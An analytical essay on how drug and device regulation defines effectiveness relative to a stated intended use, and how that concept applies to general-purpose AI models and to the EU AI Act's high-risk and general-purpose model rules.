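# Defining effectiveness for general-purpose AI without a fixed intended use

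## How drug and device law defines "it works"

Regulators judge whether a drug or medical device works by checking it against a use its maker has stated. The maker names the use and the intended patients, runs studies of that use, and asks permission to sell the product for it. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually don't single out one use as the model's purpose. The same model drafts letters, writes software, explains blood tests and teaches fractions. A hospital or school system that pays for such a model would still like to know what it is effective at, for whom, and compared with what. Medical law has dealt with those questions for more than sixty years, so its vocabulary is a good place to start.

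The central term is *intended use*, which means the use a maker states or implies for a product in its label, instructions, marketing and documents. (EU law calls this the intended purpose.) For devices sold in the United States, the federal rule *Meaning of intended uses*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, equates the term with the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. "Objective" means that regulators infer intent from outward signs, such as advertisements, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design and the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. A firm therefore cannot avoid an intended use simply by leaving it off the label. But a firm's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for another purpose does not, by itself, make that purpose an intended use.

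An *indication* is narrower. It is the condition and patient group for which a regulator has authorised a drug or device. Prescribing a drug or device outside its indication is called off-label use.

### One indication, taken apart

Wegovy is an injection of the drug semaglutide, known to most people as a weight-loss treatment. The first use listed on its label, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes, is to reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, alongside diet and exercise, in adults who have established cardiovascular disease and either obesity or overweight. This indication gives the condition, the population and the endpoint, which is the outcome a study measures. *New Indication*, a page for prescribers from the manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, lists the dose, 2.4 mg, beside the indication. The comparator, which is whatever the product is measured against, appears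 only in the trial.

| Part | Wegovy's heart indication | Where it is written |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Risk of a major cardiovascular event in someone with established cardiovascular disease | Indication |
| Population | Adults with obesity or overweight | Indication |
| Dose | 2.4 mg by injection, with diet and exercise | Beside the indication |
| Comparator | Placebo, with standard care for both groups | Trial |
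| Endpoint | Cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal stroke | Indication and trial |

In announcing the approval, the FDA described a trial that randomly assigned over 17,600 people to Wegovy or placebo. Of those on Wegovy, 6.5% had one of the listed events, against 8% of those on placebo. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is a little under a fifth of the placebo group's risk, or roughly one person spared an event for every 67 treated. Without the placebo group, the 6.5% would mean very little, because it would only be the rate at which some ill people had heart attacks or strokes or died.

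Even this careful claim goes beyond its evidence. The indication does not exclude people with diabetes, but the trial did, according to Novo Nordisk's *Reduce MACE Risk*. The FDA's *Approval Package* (2026) for Wegovy lists a separate indication for reducing excess weight, which covers children from the age of 12 with obesity. A trial of heart attacks in adults provides no evidence about the weight of a 14-year-old. Regulators therefore find semaglutide effective for specific uses, on separate evidence for each.

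The trial measured *efficacy*, a product's effect under the controlled conditions of a study. *Effectiveness* is its effect in ordinary use. Trial participants had lifestyle counselling and well-managed blood pressure and cholesterol. A patient in ordinary care may have neither, and may stop injecting after a month. US statutes blur this distinction because Congress used the word "effectiveness" for a finding that rests mainly on controlled trials. *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998), the FDA's guidance to drug makers, draws a different distinction, using "efficacy" for what a trial finds and "effectiveness" for the regulator's verdict on that finding and other data. A drug can therefore be "effective" in the American legal sense, with demonstrated efficacy and a favourable verdict from the regulator, even if nobody has measured its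 effect in ordinary use.

### The drug test

Between 1938 and 1962, an American drug maker had to show only that its product was safe. Congress added effectiveness after two years of hearings. According to the FDA, the original worry was that drug companies were making misleading and unsupported claims while charging high prices. The law accordingly judges a drug by its maker's claims rather than by a general standard of benefit. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse a drug if there is no substantial evidence that, used as its proposed label describes, it will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". In a 1973 opinion, the Supreme Court shortened the test to effective "for its intended use".

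Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The studies need a control because patients often get better, or think they do, for other reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* lists three such reasons: the disease changes course by itself, the placebo effect, and biased observation.

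The number of such studies a maker needs has been in dispute ever since. The FDA long read the law as requiring at least two, partly to guard against chance results. At the usual statistical threshold, a trial of a useless drug comes out favourable by luck about one time in forty, and two independent trials would both do so about one time in 1,600. A second trial also guards against biases peculiar to one hospital or investigator, and occasionally against fraud. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" could suffice. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a draft guidance of June 2026 makes that the default. The draft does not change the statutory standard.

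Two details of the draft matter for any product with many uses. The first is that, according to Arnold & Porter, the trials behind one indication may help to confirm a closely related one if the disease process, the drug's mechanism and the endpoints are similar enough. Someone has to argue for that similarity in each case.

The draft also ties the statistical threshold to how likely the drug was to work before the trial began. A successful trial is weaker evidence for a drug that was unlikely to work than for one with a well-understood mechanism. Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate drug in ten works and that a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 trials, 90 will correctly find an effect and about 22 will find one by chance in a drug that doesn't work, so a fifth of the apparent successes are false. If half of the candidates work, the false share falls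 below 3%.

The best test of the claim-based reading is a case in which effectiveness seemed to have no meaning. In the 1970s, terminally ill cancer patients sued for access to Laetrile, a drug the FDA had not approved, which is related to a compound in fruit kernels. A federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that they would die of cancer whatever anyone did, so there was no realistic standard for measuring a drug's effectiveness for them. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *U.S. v. Rutherford* (1979). Justice Marshall wrote that a drug can be effective without curing the patient, as long as it fulfils, "by objective indices", its sponsor's claims of longer life, better physical condition or less pain. Basing the standard on the seller's claims works well for Laetrile, whose sellers promised a lot, but doesn't help when a seller promises nothing in particular.

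### The device test

Medical devices have a different test, set out in section 860.7 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A device is effective when valid scientific evidence shows that using it "for its intended uses and conditions of use", with adequate directions and warnings, will give "clinically significant results" in "a significant portion of the target population" (the 2012 edition has the same wording). In applying this test, the FDA considers the people for whom the maker represents or intends the device, the conditions of use in its labelling and advertising, the probable benefit weighed against probable injury, and the device's reliability.

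The rule on evidence is looser for devices than for drugs. The FDA relies first on well-controlled investigations, but may also accept partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories by experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. It does not accept isolated case reports or unsubstantiated opinions as proof. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the test device in a well-controlled study to be standardised in its design and performance. This is harder to achieve for software that its maker updates every few weeks than for a hip implant.

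Device law also starts from the maker's claim. For devices that need full premarket approval, the statutory test uses the same wording as the drug test, the effect the device "purports or is represented to have", as FDA guidance on weighing benefit and risk notes. A company may ask the FDA in advance what evidence it will need, but under the U.S. Code its request must describe the conditions of use it proposes. The agency then specifies in writing what kind of evidence would show effectiveness under those conditions.

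The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market without full approval because the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, after comparing intended use, technology and performance. The intended use determines which older product the new one has to match.

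To count as effective, a product must do more than live up to its maker's claims. The device rule requires clinically significant results, so a true but trivial claim fails. The June 2026 draft on drugs similarly notes that a statistically significant effect in a large trial may still be too small to matter to patients. Under both regimes, the benefits must also justify the risks. The maker chooses the claim and the regulator decides how good the results must be, but the regulator can't set that standard without a claim to assess.

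### The same assumption outside medicine

Engineering also ties whether a product works to its intended use. ISO 9000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard for quality management, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification requires objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements, while validation requires objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use or application. A footbridge built exactly to its drawings passes verification but fails validation if it is needed to carry lorries.

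ISO 9241-11, the standard on the usability of interactive systems, applies more closely to AI models because it concerns people getting things done with a tool. It defines effectiveness as the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals, and it defines usability relative to specified users in a specified context. If someone uses a word processor to number ten footnotes and nine come out right, the shortfall in effectiveness is measurable. Without a specified goal, the word processor's effectiveness is undefined under this standard.

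Unlike drug law, neither standard requires the maker to specify the goals. A buyer, an employer, or the user could set them.

### A product without an indication

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many distinct tasks and wasn't built for any one of them. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace this to how developers train it. Developers hide words in an enormous body of text and adjust the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, until it predicts the missing words well. This is called self-supervision because the hidden words serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label the text. To predict words across every kind of writing, the model builds an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. Further training, for instance on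 answers that people have rated, makes the model better at some tasks without confining it to them. The EU's AI Act defines such a model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider places it on the market.

Developers train a program that looks for tumours in chest scans on scans paired with correct diagnoses, so the training data already defines the task. They test the program by holding back some of the scans and counting how often it gets them right. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator of a general-purpose model has no such ready-made target, because the model is trained to predict missing words, which is not what anyone wants it for.

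The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, notes that foundation models, a common name for general-purpose models, are generally not meant to have a specific medical intended use. In US law, a product counts as a medical device only if someone intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another listed medical purpose. Intended use therefore determines both whether the effectiveness test applies and what it measures. The test does not apply to a model with no medical intended use, a situation that seldom arises with drugs and scanners.

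A company that builds a medical product on a general-purpose model can define an intended use for that product, but the product may still act outside that use. In an FDA example, a tool is meant to summarise a patient's conversation with a clinician, but the underlying model invents a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The tool is then diagnosing, which is a different use with different risks. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no device based on generative AI that the FDA had authorised.

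The table for Wegovy can't be completed for a general-purpose model. The developer can specify the model's version and settings, which are something like a dose, but the rows for condition, population, comparator and endpoint stay blank. Each of the definitions above needs at least some of those entries, which leaves open what should replace the indication when the developer names none.

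## Can a product be effective without a stated use?

One possible answer is that nothing can replace the indication. On this view, asking whether a general-purpose model is effective is like asking whether a ladder is long enough without saying what it has to reach. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Effectiveness is a relation between a product, a task, the people who use the product and a comparator.
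2. A general-purpose model fixes only the product. It comes with no particular task, users or comparator.
3. The sentence "this model is effective" is therefore neither true nor false.

The conclusion applies to the claim "this model is effective" when it is made without context. In conversation, people often infer the missing details. If the head of a translation agency asks whether a model is effective, colleagues will take the question to be about translation by the agency's staff, compared with how they work now, and that question has an answer. The argument rules out a verdict that a developer could publish with the model and that would hold for any buyer.

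Drug law, device law and the engineering standards are all based on something like the first premise. Wang and colleagues provide strong recent support for the rest. They argue that tests of task-specific AI have three properties that tests of general-purpose AI lack. They are targeted, because training has already defined the task. They are well scoped, because the evaluator knows which inputs the program will receive (a tumour finder gets chest scans, for example). They are reproducible, because a second evaluator with the same inputs and metrics can check the result. Evaluators of general-purpose AI instead measure broad properties such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and the link between those scores and real work is often "quite tenuous".

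This argument is about evidence, however, whereas the conclusion above is about meaning, and a sentence can be true even if nobody can check it. Some of the three properties are also easier to recover than others. Once a hospital decides to use a model to summarise discharge letters, its evaluators again have a target and a known range of inputs. Reproducibility takes more work, because the same model can behave very differently on what looks like the same task, depending on its prompt and any further training. Evaluators can partly address this by recording the configuration (the model version, prompt, tools, settings and safeguards), but their result then applies only to that configuration. Wang and colleagues take a compatible view of the law, recommending that regulators generally target uses and their consequences rather than models.

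In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) calls "general purpose" a misleading marketing term, because a model will respond to any prompt but judging whether the response is useful requires knowing the context. Rehak's low estimate of what models can do is out of date, but the point about context doesn't depend on it.

Writing about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that general-purpose AI has no settled standard of correctness for its open-ended outputs, so even naming the task may not be enough. Suppose a police force wants a model to summarise incident reports. Two good summaries of the same report can use quite different words. A summary can also contain no false statement and still mislead by leaving out one relevant fact or dwelling on another. The developers of a face-matching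 program, by contrast, settled what counts as a correct answer when they defined the task. Relins and Birks conclude that findings from one setting transfer poorly to the next, and that each deployment has to produce its own evidence.

If they are right, a model's effectiveness at a named task could be as undefined as its effectiveness in general. But the same difficulty arises outside AI. Sergeants already judge officers' reports without a settled standard, and medical researchers measure pain by agreeing on a scale before the trial starts. A police force could ask experienced readers to compare a model's summaries with officers' own, without telling them which is which, and to count the omissions that would have changed a decision. Relins and Birks seem to accept that such evaluation is feasible. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are evaluation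 methods and findings for specific policing tasks, and they call that standard achievable. Their paper supports testing one task at a time more than it supports giving up on effectiveness.

### Broad uses that regulators accept

The first premise requires a task but doesn't limit how broad it may be, and regulators accept some very broad ones. The FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), guidance for device makers, sorts the uses of a treatment device into five levels, from general to specific: a function (cutting), a type of tissue (soft tissue), an organ (the liver), a disease or patient group (removing tumours that have spread to the liver) and an effect on the patient's outcome (more lasting remissions).

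A maker can therefore sell a laser for cutting soft tissue without naming any disease. The claim still includes a task, the user is obviously a surgeon, and anyone in the operating theatre can inspect the endpoint. The usual evidence is again a comparison with an older device on measures such as the ability to destroy tissue, sometimes with clinical data.

Makers often want to add a specific use to a general one. The FDA explains in the guidance when it will treat the specific use as part of the general one, so the maker doesn't need to file a full application for approval. It gives nine worked examples, six of which appear below.

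| Device and general use | Specific use | Covered? | A main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide laser, resurfacing skin | Removing wrinkles | Yes | Very similar endpoint |
| Stomach-bacterium test, patients with ulcers | Children with ulcers | Yes | Much existing knowledge of the test at different ages |
| Ultrasound, examining soft tissue | Picking out tendons and nerves | Yes | No significant added risk |
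| Ultrasound, examining soft tissue | Telling benign from malignant breast lesions | No | A missed cancer could delay a biopsy |
| Radiofrequency device, destroying soft tissue in urology | Treating prostate cancer | No | The endpoint becomes the patient's health |
| Excimer laser, cutting soft tissue | Correcting short sight | No | The endpoint becomes sharpness of vision |

(Refusals are over-represented here. According to the FDA, it clears the vast majority of such requests.)

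The prostate case shows the limits of a broad claim most clearly. Nobody doubted that the device could destroy prostate tissue, but evidence about tissue could not show whether destroying it would leave the patient better off. The agency also considers whether a device is more of a tool that helps a doctor perform a task, like a scalpel, or more of a treatment in itself, like a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. By analogy, a model that drafts a letter for a doctor to correct is closer to the scalpel, while one that decides which patients the doctor sees is closer to the shock-wave machine.

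A broad claim can extend to a disease that nobody knew about when the maker wrote the label. Condoms had long been labelled for preventing sexually transmitted disease in general when HIV appeared. The FDA let makers add HIV to the label by the easier route despite concerns about how much effectiveness data existed. It weighed those concerns against the identical mechanism, the established safety record and the large potential benefit to public health.

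Cancer drugs provide another test, because the FDA has approved some of them for any tumour with a particular molecular marker, wherever in the body it began. It first did so in May 2017, when it approved pembrolizumab for advanced tumours whose cells can no longer repair certain copying errors in their DNA. *Tissue-agnostic biomarkers in solid tumors*, a review, explains that as these errors accumulate, the tumour makes more abnormal proteins, and drugs that remove restraints on the immune system then work better against it. According to *FDA approval summary*, the FDA based its decision on this shared biology and on results in 149 patients with 15 types of tumour, 39.6% of whom responded, meaning roughly that their tumours shrank by a set amount or disappeared.

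None of the five trials had a control group, as ESMO's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Pembrolizumab* notes. In effect, they compared the drug with the ordinary course of the disease. The FDA says in its draft guidance *Tissue Agnostic Drug Development in Oncology* (2022) that it can interpret response rates without a control group because tumours do not generally shrink untreated.

The evidence was also uneven across cancer types, as 90 of the 149 patients had colorectal cancer. According to *Evaluating Tissue-Agnostic Approvals in Thoracic and Head and Neck Malignancies*, the trial that supplied most of the chest, head and neck cases reported one patient with squamous cell cancer of the head and neck and none with non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, although the indication covered both.

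Under the draft guidance, such a leap can be justified by a strong scientific rationale, results in several cancers that share the marker, and circumstances such as a lack of other treatments. Results should not be "heavily weighted" towards one cancer, and a company that enrols only lung cancer patients may get only a lung cancer indication. If later data show that the drug doesn't work in some type of tumour, the FDA will review them and act as appropriate.

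Experience since then supports that caution. *Understanding the Promise and Challenges of Tumor-Agnostic Therapy* (Myat, Thein and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33.3% of 504 patients given pembrolizumab for more than 30 types of cancer responded, but the rate was 48.5% in endometrial cancer and 18.2% in pancreatic cancer. The FDA also approved dabrafenib with trametinib for tumours with a particular mutation in the BRAF gene, but excluded colorectal cancer, which was already known to resist the drugs. Only 12% of 43 colorectal patients with the mutation had responded, because their tumour cells could reactivate the growth signal that the drugs were meant to block.

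The eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* exempts makers of "general purpose articles", such as chemical reagents and laboratory equipment, from registering with the FDA as device makers. The exemption applies if people trained in using the articles generally know what they are for, and the maker does not label or promote them for medical uses. The FDA doesn't ask for evidence that these articles work, so the exemption doesn't show that a product can be effective without a stated use. CustomsMobile's *General purpose laboratory equipment labeled or promoted for a specific medical use* reproduces the companion rule, under which equipment becomes a medical device once its maker promotes it for a specific medical use. Such equipment is in the class with the lightest controls and is generally exempt from premarket notification. The training condition also matters for AI, because a chemist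 who buys a centrifuge already knows what it can and can't do, but many people who open a chatbot don't.

The first premise therefore holds, but a task can be much broader than a single disease. When regulators allowed a broad use, they had an endpoint that made sense across all the uses it included and a reason to expect a similar effect in each. Both conditions are hard to meet for general-purpose models. Tumour shrinkage means much the same thing in the liver and the lung, but no single endpoint measures both whether code works and whether a patient was sent to the right clinic. A latent general capability could serve as a shared mechanism, but whether models have one is a separate, empirical question.

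### How finely to count uses

If "cutting soft tissue" is an acceptable use, a developer might propose "answering requests in text" for its model. The model would then have a stated use, and the second premise would be false.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, show that how general a system appears depends on how its use is described. Their example is a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (writing by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word). The system does the same thing in each case, but it appears very general under the first description and specialised under the last. El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, but admit that this is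 not fully rigorous. On that count, a language model that offers only next-token prediction is specialised, even though people can use it to get a contract, a poem or a diagnosis.

A developer can thus always find one description that covers everything its model does, but "answering requests in text" has no endpoint because it provides no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. The FDA's five steps suggest what more specific descriptions might look like. The entries in the right-hand column below are invented.

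| Step | Treatment device | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Cut | Summarise |
| Material | Soft tissue | Medical text |
| Place | Liver | Hospital discharge letters |
| Condition or population | Tumours that have spread to the liver | Letters for patients with heart failure |
| Effect on outcome | More lasting remissions | Fewer return visits to hospital |

An evaluator still needs a rule for how finely to divide uses, and device law has a workable one. In 1976, a congressional committee wrote that the FDA should read "substantial equivalence" narrowly where the differences between two devices bear on safety and effectiveness, and not where they don't. Applied to AI models, that means treating two tasks as separate uses when they have different endpoints, when mistakes have different consequences, or when there is reason to expect different success rates. Translating letters that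 arrive on different days is a single use, because the day affects none of these. Translating menus and translating surgical consent forms are separate uses, because a mistake in a consent form could lead a patient to agree to the wrong operation. Translating French and translating a language with very little written text are probably separate too, because there is reason to expect different success rates.

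When evaluators split a use into narrower ones, each new use needs its own evidence. If they kept splitting, every request would become its own use, and they could learn nothing about the next request from any test result. Drug regulators stop long before that point. Wegovy's heart trial treated its participants as one population, although their medical histories must have differed in many ways.

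In police work, the use of a model's output can change after the model has produced it. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like an administrative convenience until a supervisor reads it when deciding whether to escalate a safeguarding concern (a worry that someone is at risk of harm). The officer who requested the summary may not have known it would be used this way. An evaluator who classifies uses by what people type into the model will count this one as office work.

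### Averaging over uses

"This model is effective" might also be shorthand for a claim about many uses at once. If it means effective for at least one use, it is true of almost anything, including a brick. If it means effective for every use, it is false of every product there is. The remaining candidate is an average:

E = Σ w(u) × e(u)

Here u is a use, e(u) is the model's score on that use, and w(u) is the use's weight. The weights add up to 1, and Σ means adding up the results for all uses. Pembrolizumab's overall response rate is an average of this kind, with each cancer weighted by its share of the patients enrolled. A trial with only endometrial and pancreatic patients could have produced a response rate anywhere from about 18% to about 48%, depending on the mix.

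Suppose two models have the following scores on three uses. All the figures are invented, and the last two columns are weights for two buyers.

| Use | Model A | Model B | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.90 | 0.75 | 60% | 20% |
| Translation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 30% | 30% |
| Triage (sorting patients by urgency) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 10% | 50% |

For the software firm, model A scores 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.83 and model B scores 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.77. For the hospital, A scores 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.67 and B scores 0.15 + 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.79. The ranking reverses although neither model has changed. Translation doesn't affect the ranking, because the two models are equally good at it. A scores 0.15 higher than B on coding and 0.30 lower on triage, so it leads only when coding has more than twice the weight of triage.

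Without agreed weights, then, an evaluator cannot say here whether A is more effective than B. That would be possible if A were at least as good as B on every use and better on some, because A would then score at least as high under any weights. Evaluators should therefore look for comparisons of this kind first.

The average also needs a comparator. Suppose that current practice, without either model, scores 0.85 on coding, 0.60 on translation and 0.75 on triage. The software firm's present average is then 0.765, and both models improve on it, though B does so only slightly. The hospital's present average is 0.725, which model A would lower and model B would raise. Even at the software firm, A's good average includes triage that is 25 percentage points worse than current practice, and better code does not make up for a patient waiting too long. The FDA excluded colorectal cancer from the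 approved use of dabrafenib and trametinib because the drugs had failed there, despite good results in other cancers.

The arithmetic also assumes that a point on one use is worth as much as a point on another. If the coding score is the share of programs that run correctly and the triage score is the share of patients placed in the right category, a point on each may not be equally valuable. Someone has to decide how many working programs are worth one correctly sorted patient, and that decision is itself a weight.

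### Who sets the weights

A developer that chooses its own weights can choose ones that make its model look better. In the example, the maker of model A only has to emphasise coding. Weighting uses by revenue looks more objective, but it gives little importance to uses that matter a great deal to people who can't pay much. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence as a system that generates hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. The researchers interpret this as weighting uses by their financial value, and point out that by this standard, investment firm BlackRock's trading system and Google's advertising system are probably more "general" than language models.

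A buyer is better placed to set weights. A hospital knows roughly how much triage, translation and coding it does and bears many of the consequences, so it can reasonably set weights for its own purchase, though they wouldn't apply to a school. A regulator could set weights for a whole country, but it would be making a political judgement about whose tasks matter most and would have to revise that judgement as people found new uses.

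A developer could identify a model's uses by sorting stored conversations by task and counting them, but the counts would show how often people use the model for each task, not how much depends on it. A model might handle a thousand requests for birthday messages for every question about chest pain. Relins and Birks's incident summary shows that records may not reveal the stakes, because the important decision happens later and somewhere else. The counts also depend on how finely someone has divided the uses, so the problem of description remains.

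Usage records have a worse defect, which is that people stop using a model for tasks it does badly. Suppose the hospital buys model A, finds it poor at triage, and stops using it for that. The remaining requests are 40% coding and 60% translation, so A's average rises from 0.67 to 0.84, even though the model has not improved and the hospital has lost the help it most wanted. Weights should therefore come from the work people need done, such as the hospital's caseload before it bought the model, and the evaluator should fix them before seeing any scores. Usage records can still help reveal tasks nobody had thought of.

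Many purposes don't require a single number. In its draft guidance on tumour-marker drugs, the FDA expects the label to describe results across cancer types. It suggests listing each patient's response instead of a percentage when very few patients had a particular cancer. A model developer could similarly publish a score for each use, along with the comparator and the number of cases behind it. The software firm and the hospital could then apply their own weights, and both would see that model A is bad at triage.

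## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European legislators faced the problem of AI without a fixed intended use while they were writing the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act puts its most detailed duties on the providers of *high-risk* AI systems. (A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name.) Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the use its provider intends. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Software that ranks footballers for a fantasy league would not count as high-risk, even if it worked in the same way as the CV-sorting software.

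AI can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first covers AI that is itself a product already requiring an independent check under EU product law, or that helps keep such a product safe. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment, credit, border control and the courts.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including its specific context and conditions. The evidence for it is what the provider says in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Unlike the American device rule, the definition doesn't mention the product's design or distribution.

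Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but could result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't imply bad faith. A teacher who sets final grades with a tool sold for giving pupils feedback is misusing it, much as a doctor who prescribes a drug off-label is using it outside its indication.

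The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of both kinds of use, but has to test performance only for the intended purpose. So the maker of a credit-scoring system should consider what could go wrong if landlords used it to choose tenants, but doesn't have to test whether the score predicts anything about tenants.

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently, and can be integrated into a variety of other products. The definition also mentions self-supervised training. Marketing helps determine a system's intended purpose, but it does not affect whether a model counts as general-purpose.

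The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system adds what people need to use it, such as an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. Most of the difficulties discussed below concern these general-purpose systems.

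### How the Act came to have two tracks

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by risk, which it judged by use. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, records that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during negotiations. They tried three quite different solutions before agreeing on it.

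In November 2021, a compromise text from the Council's presidency left general-purpose systems outside the law until somebody gave them a regulated purpose. Whoever did so would count as the provider. The Council's agreed position of December 2022, adopted less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would instead have applied high-risk requirements, adapted by later rules, to the provider of any general-purpose system that could serve a high-risk use. The provider would be exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions and did so in good faith.

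The Parliament's position of June 2023 set requirements for the model itself, which it called a foundation model. Developers would have had to design these models for "appropriate levels of performance" throughout their lifecycle, as well as for safety, predictability and other properties. Of all the drafts, this came closest to requiring effectiveness from a product with no intended use, but it didn't explain how to decide what level was appropriate without a specified task.

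According to the European Parliament's summary, the final Act regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. The Act dropped the performance duty for models and the Council's rule on good-faith exclusions. Article 25 kept a version of the 2021 idea that a person who changes a product's purpose can become its provider.

In practice, the model track classifies models by capability only loosely, because its numerical thresholds measure the computation used in training. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's indicative test treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, or images or video from text, and its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk.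 The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes the word "competently", but the indicative test does not check whether the model does any task competently.

### What each track requires about performance

| | High-risk system | General-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings it in | Intended purpose | Generality, judged mainly by training compute and type of output | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
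| What the provider must show about performance | Accuracy appropriate to the purpose, with the metrics stated in the instructions | Results of its own evaluations, and information for firms building on the model | The same, plus evaluations aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks |
| Minimum level of performance | "Appropriate" to the purpose | None | None |
| Proof of benefit to users | Not required | Not required | Not required |

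The high-risk column comes closest to the medical model. The provider names a purpose, tests against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and has to describe performance for the groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used. These steps put something in three rows of the Wegovy table, but the comparator is still missing. The provider of a recruitment tool could report that the tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 80% of candidates (an invented figure) without showing that employers who use it hire better people than employers who don't. An AI system that is also a medical device has to meet clinical evidence rules, but those come from EU device law rather than the AI Act.

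The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must document its training, testing and evaluation results, and tell firms that build on the model what it can and can't do. A developer could meet this duty with a mediocre model, as long as the documents described it accurately.

Systemic-risk evaluations are even further from a test of effectiveness. A voluntary code of practice sets out the risks developers should look for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On many of these tests, a high score indicates greater risk, and a developer could pass all of them with a model too weak to be either dangerous or useful.

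### Paragraph 12

A general-purpose system such as a chatbot does not fit neatly into either track. The model inside it is subject to separate duties, but people can use the chatbot for almost anything on the Annex III list, which raises the question of whether the chatbot itself is high-risk. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission addressed this question in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

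Under paragraph 12 of the draft, the assessment of intended purpose starts with everything the provider publishes about the product, including the technical documentation, terms of service and advertising. If this material presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the whole system is then high-risk. The Commission adds that this holds in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

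A disclaimer alone does not exclude a use from a system's intended purpose. If a provider's terms of service exclude recruitment but its website shows a manager shortlisting candidates with the product, the provider has still promoted that use. The draft requires limits on use to be clear, concrete and coherent across all of the provider's materials.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the result as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems. This could affect many products because, according to the firm, many providers explicitly advertise theirs for human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

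Such a presumption makes sense because providers could otherwise avoid duties by being vague. This would be the easiest strategy if the provider's own words fix the intended purpose and only certain purposes bring duties. A company selling a CV sorter would face the full set of requirements, but one whose product also marks exams and assesses loans would face none of them if it called the product an assistant.

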